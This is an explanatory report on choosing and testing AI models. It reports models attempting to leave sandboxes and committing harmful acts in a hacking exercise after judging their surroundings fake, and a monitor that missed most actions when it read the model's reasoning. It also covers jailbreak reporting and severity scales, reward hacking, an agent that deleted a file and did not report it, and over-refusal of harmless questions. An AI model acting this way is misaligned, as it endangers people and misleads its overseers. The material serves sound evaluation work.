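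People usually worry that a model behaves better when it notices a test, which makes the results too optimistic. The Claude incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse because it has concluded that nothing around it is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of that evidence to other copies of the model, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

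Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. One of its monitors had the same problem, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

The company has since built simulated tests based on the incidents. One is a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and another is a different kind of technical task that a model can't finish without leaving its sandbox. The table shows how often six of the eight models misbehaved.

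| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored similarly in the first test but not in the second, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from second best of these six to worst. In a third simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, all eight models scored 0%. Someone who ran only that test would have thought Mythos 5 was as safe as its successors. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running these tests is designed to provoke misconduct.

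In every run of the hacking exercise with a severely harmful act, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The models were right that the exercise was a simulation, but the models in two of the real incidents had drawn the same conclusion about the live internet. Models train largely in simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines them to assume they are in one when unsure. A bad score therefore deserves attention even when the model recognised the test, since it may behave the same way in a real situation that it thinks is simulated. For the same reason, little can be inferred from a good score if the model may mistake real use for a simulation.

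### How outsiders report what they find

Once a model is released, many more people look for its weaknesses than any developer could hire. Their findings help only if they reach the developer. One route is a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept grading on criteria they couldn't see.

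Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, and security researchers have traditionally waited a few months before publishing. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is closer to that tradition. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with the company.

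Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that jailbreaks need long-term work and that users can report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak using a few examples, and that the in-product forms have no place to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may have a legal reason for silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues them.

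Because of these differences, public lists of jailbreaks are a poor basis for comparing models. A company that invites reports will collect more of them than one that ignores them, and a confidentiality agreement can keep both totals from the public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish statistics after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and a free tool called FLARE-AI began sending it reports about AI in July 2026. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have already shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with each other, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. That can improve the members' models, but buyers don't see the findings.

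### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Developers still grade the severity of jailbreaks by their own standards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common rating based on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The rating is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

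An earlier draft from Anthropic shows how such a rating can work, though it covers only cyber jailbreaks and the Forum's details may differ. Graders score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it.

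If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the grading stops at 0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak rates 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise even if the model doesn't change, because a secret jailbreak becomes easier to discover once someone posts it online. So buyers should check the date of a rating before comparing it with another.

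A common scale would make it harder for a company to play down a finding, as long as outsiders can check the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Even then, the rating applies to one jailbreak, not the whole model.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

All these channels depend on the developer being able to fix the problem. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter or replace the model, and every user gets the change with their next request. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't change or delete their copies. Anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep the old files and can also remove the safeguards. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed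 ones.

A company that uses an open-weight model responsibly can still protect its own customers by installing the corrected version or adding a filter, but it has to learn of the problem and do the work itself. Keeping a jailbreak secret for a few months gives such companies time to prepare, though it won't remove the weakness from an attacker's copy. The developer can keep a serious flaw out of every copy only by finding it before publishing the weights.

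## How to choose a model from benchmark and red-team results

A buyer can choose a model in five steps: describe the intended use and the likely attackers, shortlist models using benchmarks, red-team the shortlisted models inside the system that will run them, compare the results, and test again whenever something changes. A developer can follow the same steps to choose between versions of its own model.

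### Describing the use and the attacker

A company might want an assistant to answer customers' emails and look up their orders. The main threat is a stranger who hides instructions in an email to get another customer's address. This attacker can send as many emails as they like, but can't see the assistant's instructions or alter the model. Another company might want a chatbot for its chemists. That company can suspend an employee's account after a few suspicious requests, but one wrong answer could do far more damage than a leaked address.

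The first company should look for results on prompt injection, and the second for results on chemical misuse and over-refusal. They should also plan for different numbers of attempts, which can change the choice of model. Before seeing any scores, both should write down the failure rate that would rule a model out. Otherwise they may be tempted to set the limit just above the result of the model they already prefer.

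There is little direct evidence here on how organisations choose models, but comparison sites may reflect what buyers ask for. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* compared models on intelligence, speed and cost, and its recommendation tool let users prioritise those three but not safety. A company that relied on the tool alone would choose without seeing any red-team results, though it could test safety itself afterwards.

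### Screening many models before attacking a few

Benchmark screening comes first because it is cheaper than red teaming. Suppose a benchmark run costs $200 per model and a red-team campaign costs $10,000 per model. Red teaming 30 candidates would cost $300,000, while benchmarking all 30 and red teaming the best four would cost $46,000.

A general capability ranking is a reasonable place to start. The fifth version of the Intelligence Index, announced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, which reduces the risk of contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Trailing by one point is a poor reason to rule out a model, and a company that wants an email assistant should give the knowledge-work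 tests more weight than the total score.

Safety benchmarks can be part of the same screening. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight of them across 192 models for the UK AI Security Institute. Three qualities explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A buyer who runs all eight may therefore be measuring the same few things repeatedly. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score when each was chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. However, the short test has any weakness of the full benchmark, and ten questions are too few to show that a model fails less than once in 200 attempts.

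Buyers also need to check which version of a benchmark a score comes from. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests directly. A model could do well on HELM's version and badly on the original. The lab also lists HELM's version as saturated.

Screening can eliminate a good model before anyone red-teams it. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the October index, so a buyer who shortlisted only those five would have tested only two companies' models. That might do little harm if the buyer's main worry is jailbreaks. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions in Gray Swan's tests, so the company with the email assistant could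 have excluded some of its best candidates.

A buyer who wrongly rejects a model for its benchmark scores would not notice the mistake, because the rejected model has no attack results to compare. Setting the capability cut-off at what the job requires is safer than keeping a fixed number of top models. If too many models remain to test, the buyer can shorten the list but keep one or two lower-scoring models that did well in published red teaming.

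### Attacking the finalists inside the intended system

The buyer should then give each finalist the instructions, tools and filters it would have in deployment, and test them all with the same attackers, goals, number of attempts and judge. If the attackers improve with practice, the buyer should vary the order of the models so that the same model doesn't always face the most experienced attackers.

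The attackers should also record their effort. In its pilot study, NIST asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how hard it had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. These questions take almost no effort to ask, and the answers can help distinguish between two models that both fail eventually. A precise definition of failure also helps. In 111 of 741 judgements, NIST's annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken one of its rules.

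Testing the whole system avoids the common problem of evaluators treating filters differently in published scores. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. The system has stopped 90% of the requests, but the model has refused only 75% of those that reached it. Ubicloud, a cloud company, would report the 75%, because it leaves blocked requests out of a model's score and lists them separately. That figure is more useful to someone who will run the model without the provider's filter, while the 90% is more useful to a customer who will always use the filter.

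### Three ways to combine the results

The buyer has to combine the benchmark and red-team results. In this example, three invented models each have a capability score out of 100 and a break rate, which is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The buyer can subtract the break rate from 100 and take a weighted average of the result and the capability score, giving capability, for example, 70% or 50% of the weight. Alternatively, the buyer can reject every model above a maximum break rate, here 0.5%, and choose the most capable of the rest.

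| Invented model | Capability | Break rate per attempt | Average, 70/30 | Average, 50/50 | Limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 6% | **84.2** | 87.0 | Rejected |
| B | 76 | 1% | 82.9 | **87.5** | Rejected |
| C | 70 | 0.3% | 78.9 | 84.9 | **Chosen** |

Each rule leads to a different model. Under the weighted average, the choice between A and B changes when capability's weight crosses about 56%. Weights of 50% and 60% therefore lead to different choices, and few buyers could explain why they had used one rather than the other. Model C has the best average only if capability's weight is below about 10%.

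Averaging undervalues C because it counts changes in percentage points. Going from B to C cuts successful attacks by 70%, but this raises the safety score by only 0.7 points, while the capability score falls by six. Averaging also lets capability make up for any amount of danger. That may be acceptable when a successful attack produces a rude reply, but not when it produces help with a weapon.

A limit prevents this trade, but it would reject a model with a break rate of 0.51% however capable it was, and it can leave the buyer with no acceptable model. If the buyer in this example had shortlisted only models with a capability score above 75, they would have excluded C before the attacks began, and neither remaining model would have met the limit. The buyer might then have relaxed the limit and taken B without learning that C met the original one.

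The measured rate is also only an estimate of the true rate. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts on C and succeed three times. The measured rate is 0.3%, but the buyer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.78%, which is over the limit. With 12 successes in 4,000 attempts, this upper bound falls to about 0.49%. B has roughly a 7% chance of scoring 0.5% or less in 1,000 attempts by luck. A buyer who wants to be confident that a model meets the limit should compare the limit with the upper bound, and pay for enough attempts that a model can pass.

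### What repeated attempts do to the choice

Few attackers stop after one try. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of attempts. The next table uses this chance instead of the single-attempt break rate and keeps the 70/30 weights.

| Invented model | Broken within 10 attempts | Average, 70/30 | Broken within 100 attempts | Average, 70/30 |
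|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 72.2 | 99.8% | 56.1 |
| B | 10% | **80.3** | 63% | 64.2 |
| C | 3% | 78.1 | 26% | **71.2** |

With the same weights, A is the best choice for a single attempt, B for ten and C for 100. The number of attempts matters as much as the weights, and is easier to justify because it follows from the threat model. The company that can suspend its chemists' accounts might plan for ten attempts per person, while the one that accepts emails from strangers should plan for hundreds.

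A 46% success rate over ten attempts is close to what testers have found in practice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% with ten attempts. Under the same assumption of independence, this corresponds to a break rate of about 6.7% per attempt.

Because some requests get past the model more easily than others, C's 26% is the most to expect from attackers who just repeat the same attempt. Attackers who learn from each refusal could exceed that rate, so the buyer should measure repeated attempts directly when the decision depends on them.

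### Over-refusal as a cost

A buyer who looks only at break rates will tend to choose a model that refuses too much. Suppose B refuses 2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and C refuses 12%. A hospital service receives 50,000 such questions a year, for example about overdoses, and 1,000 independent attack attempts. The hospital should expect about ten successful attacks and 1,000 refusals of legitimate questions with B, and about three successful attacks and 6,000 refusals with C. Whether preventing about seven successful attacks is worth refusing 5,000 more legitimate questions depends on what the attackers would obtain and on whether patients can get the answers elsewhere.

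Public tests of over-refusal have some of the same problems as other benchmarks. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound unsafe, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated. FORTRESS, a test from Scale AI, includes 500 harmless prompts. According to Scale Labs, when a provider's filter blocks a prompt, the test scores a harmful prompt as causing no harm but doesn't count a harmless one as refused. A provider that blocked everything would therefore get a perfect score on both measures.

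Some good answers are neither refusals nor full compliance. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a celebration or building an explosive. OpenAI trained the model to be as helpful as it safely can, rather than only to decide whether to refuse. A judge that recognises only refusal and full compliance may mark a careful partial answer as a failure. Buyers can avoid these problems by collecting harmless but sensitive questions from their own users and having someone who knows the subject grade the answers.

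### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help buyers weigh refusals against helpfulness. Its leaderboard listed 56 models at launch. The index includes the company's own adversarial test and adapted versions of four public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench.

The index compares harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, so that a model that refuses everything about chemistry can't make up for it by answering questions about cooking. The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the first.

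Any such average can hide large differences between models. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for the rest. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, as would one that refused 90% and answered 98%. Yet the second model would let through ten times as many harmful requests as the first and turn away a tenth as many harmless ones. Buyers should therefore look at the two rates before the combined score. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of dangerous behaviour into one rank, so buyers should look at the individual test results first there too.

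The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context, and defers malicious tool calls to a later version. So it would help the company with the chemists more than the one with the email assistant.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which include safety filters, but runs open-weight models itself without separate filters. This is a sensible way to imitate a criminal, who would leave the filters off a downloaded model. The comparison is less fair for a buyer who plans to add filters, because part of the gap between a closed and an open-weight model may come from the filters rather than the models.

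Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index. Two dozen other organisations supported the work, including model developers and companies that sell security testing. Industry partners also identified the harms of most concern. Companies with products to sell therefore had a say in what the index measures, though this doesn't show that any partner influenced a score.

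### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

For its Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks across nine areas of risk and publishes a separate result for each, so a buyer can pick out the relevant ones. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which makes them hard to train against but prevents buyers from checking whether the items resemble their own use. Its results for three models released in November 2026 show the format.

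| Model | Chemical misuse, breaks per attempt | Biological misuse, breaks per attempt | Reward hacking, share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Reward hacking means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that in one of them, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

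The three models rank in the same order on all three tests, but that order does not hold for every risk. Faisal reports good results for Google on prompt injection, and a 94.3% attack success rate against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, apparently within 15 attempts. If so, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, and a buyer shouldn't compare it with the single-attempt rates in the table.

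Models from the same family can also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Small gaps between models are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank it against a model with a similar rate.

A buyer shouldn't reject or accept a model just because its weights are public. In press coverage of the tracker, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst. But on reward hacking, two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), did worse than all four open-weight models (16.6% to 44.1%). *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found open-weight and closed models about equally safe overall, except in biology. The two projects used different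 tests and models, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings to cite in their model cards. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks and is one of the Safety Index's supporters. The tracker has listed a result for Nvidia's Nemotron with "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be a Gray Swan product. Nemotron's poor scores suggest that Gray Swan isn't shielding a partner, though a company that sells protection might also gain from showing that models need it.

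Such ties are common in this field. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. A buyer can reduce the risk by giving more weight to results that evaluators with different customers agree on. For instance, FAR.AI also found OpenAI's model much more expensive to break than Google's, although it tested earlier versions.

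### ARIA and the worst of three tests

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) adds evidence from ordinary use, which both rankings lack. Besides fixed prompts and red teaming, NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes a third level, field testing, in which people use an application as a normal customer would. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that the pilot study covered seven applications from five organisations.

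In the pilot described in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the researchers averaged the ten-point risk scores from annotators and testers within each of three levels, then used the highest (worst) average as the overall score.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (worst) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
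| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test, so leaving out any one kind would have made one application look better. Field testers gave the television chatbot a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 each for being unhelpful and giving incomplete answers. It may have been withholding harmless information to avoid giving away the plot, and a test for spoilers alone would have missed this.

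Taking the worst score keeps an average from hiding a serious problem, but it also makes the result sensitive to noise. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a small sample of fixed prompts. Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models, partly because they haven't yet measured the uncertainty, and each application in the table had a different task. A buyer using this method would need to give every finalist the same task and enough testers to distinguish a poor model from chance variation, and the pilot had 51 red-teamers but only 19 field testers.

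### Retesting after updates

The buyer should recheck the choice after the provider updates the model, and after changing the instructions, filters or tools. A new tool needs particular attention because it can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action. The buyer should repeat the attacks that worked before, try some new ones and run the harmless questions again.

A provider may also change a hosted model without the customer noticing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method could detect both a change of model behind the same service and simple attempts by a model to underperform. Because the method can work with few questions, a customer could run a short check every week and start a new red-team campaign only when the answers shift. The check would probably miss a small change in a rare failure, so scheduled campaigns are still worthwhile for a system that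 could do serious harm.

It also helps to keep the runner-up's results and the code needed to run it. If an update pushes the chosen model over the limit, the buyer can then repeat the attacks on the runner-up and switch, instead of starting again with 30 candidates.
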